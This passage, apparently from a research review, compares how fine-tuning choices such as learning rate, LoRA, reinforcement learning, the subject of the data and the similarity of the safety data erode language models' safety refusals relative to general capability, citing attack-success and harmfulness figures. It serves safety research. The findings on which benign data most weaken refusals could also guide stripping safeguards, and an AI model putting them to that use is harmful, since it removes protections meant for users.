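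A small example shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 30%, another with probability 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the two correct ones at 75% and 25%, a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If a supervised dataset contains only the second answer, the model learns to give it every time. This model is also always correct, but its divergence from the original is ln 10, or 2.30.

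Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtering gives the smallest possible divergence among distributions that contain only correct answers. They also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest solution the model can represent, under idealized assumptions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

Further experiments suggest that where the training answers come from matters more than the training method. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A preference method that used answers from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the small image-classifying network, supervised training on labels constructed to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

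The same reasoning could apply to refusals. A model's own answers start in its usual way, so training on them should disturb the opening tokens less. This fits the result of Fraser and colleagues' control experiment. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals, and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* focuses on safety and reasoning. The two studies suggest that reinforcement learning reduces the losses of both safety and capability, without showing which it reduces more.

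### The subject of the new data

Harmless datasets can differ greatly in how much they weaken the same model's safety. In Alssum and colleagues' unprotected runs, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time after training on mathematics but 6.2% of the time after training on the sentiment of film reviews. All runs used the same learning rate (0.00005), batch size (5) and number of epochs (3). Mathematics and sentiment each had 5,000 examples, or 3,000 steps, so the number of updates can't explain the difference. Code had twice as many examples, but the attack success rate after code training was between the other two.

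A likely reason is the length of the answers. A sentiment label gives the model very little text to imitate, whereas a worked solution trains it to produce many unfamiliar tokens. The sentiment task was also easy (final accuracy was 95.4%), so its gradients may have become small early in training. The sentiment model may also have answered harmful requests with something like a label, which the judge could have counted as safe. Alssum and colleagues don't report how coherent the replies were.

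When harmful examples made up 10% of the film-review data, attack success rose to 78.3%, slightly above the 76.7% for mathematics with the same share of harmful examples. The earlier low figure for sentiment therefore doesn't mean that this model's refusals were robust. The study reports accuracy only on each new task, so it doesn't show whether mathematics also caused more general forgetting than sentiment.

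### Similarity between the alignment data and the new data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals last longer when the original safety data differ from the later fine-tuning data in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They taught base versions of Llama-2 to follow instructions and included safety examples that were similar to the fine-tuning data, dissimilar to them or randomly chosen. They measured similarity by comparing the internal states that a model without safety training produced for each example. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on Alpaca or SAMSum.

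The table gives results for models aligned with 5,000 safety examples. Harmfulness is the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Safety data | Harmfulness before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | MT-Bench before / after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 7.01 / 6.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | Random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 7.28 / 6.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% | 7.11 / 6.78 |
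| Llama-2-13B | Most similar | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.3% | 7.68 / 5.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | Random | 11.3% | 53.3% | 76.3% | 7.34 / 6.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | Least similar | 10.3% | 48.7% | 70.0% | 7.76 / 5.96 |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in every benign comparison, including four with only 1,000 safety examples. But most of the gaps between models trained on the most and least similar data were only 3 to 9 points, and on a test of roughly 300 requests, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4 points. The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model after training on SAMSum, but 6.3 points of it existed before that training.

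The amount of safety data mattered more for the 7-billion-parameter model. When Hsiung and colleagues used all their roughly 7,700 safety examples, its harmfulness after training on Alpaca was 32.3%, compared with 45% to 56% for the versions with 1,000 examples. The larger model's high harmfulness after training on SAMSum fits Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models return to earlier behavior faster, although the pattern is much weaker after Alpaca.

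Hsiung and colleagues also report MT-Bench scores before and after training on Alpaca, so the two losses can be compared directly. If safety is measured as the share of requests that get no harmful reply, and MT-Bench loss as a share of the score above the minimum of 1, all 14 aligned models lost a larger share of their safety than of their MT-Bench score. The ratio of safety loss to MT-Bench loss ranged from 1.2 to about 20, though the highest value is very uncertain because it depends on an MT-Bench drop of only 0.12 points. The ratio did not rise or fall consistently with similarity.

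### The conditions compared

The final table combines these results with earlier ones on the same conditions. Blank cells mark effects that none of the studies isolated. The ratio changes most clearly in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs on 100 and 5,000 examples.

| Condition | Loss of safety | Loss of general capability | Safety loss relative to capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Smaller | Smaller, mainly on tests with written answers | |
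| Larger batches | Usually smaller | | |
| Mixing in the original weights | Smaller | Smaller | Little change in CapTrack |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Smaller after the same number of examples | Smaller after the same number of examples | |
| Fewer trained LoRA weights | | Smaller | |
| 5,000 examples instead of 100 | Little further change | Much larger | Lower, and below 1 in Llama models |
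| DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning | Smaller in CapTrack, no clear difference in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests | Smaller in CapTrack | |
| ORPO instead of supervised fine-tuning | Smaller on mathematics, little difference elsewhere | | |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards instead of supervised fine-tuning | Smaller | Smaller | |
| Mathematics or code instead of sentiment | Much larger | | |
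| Safety data less similar to the new data | Slightly smaller in most cases | No consistent change | No consistent change |
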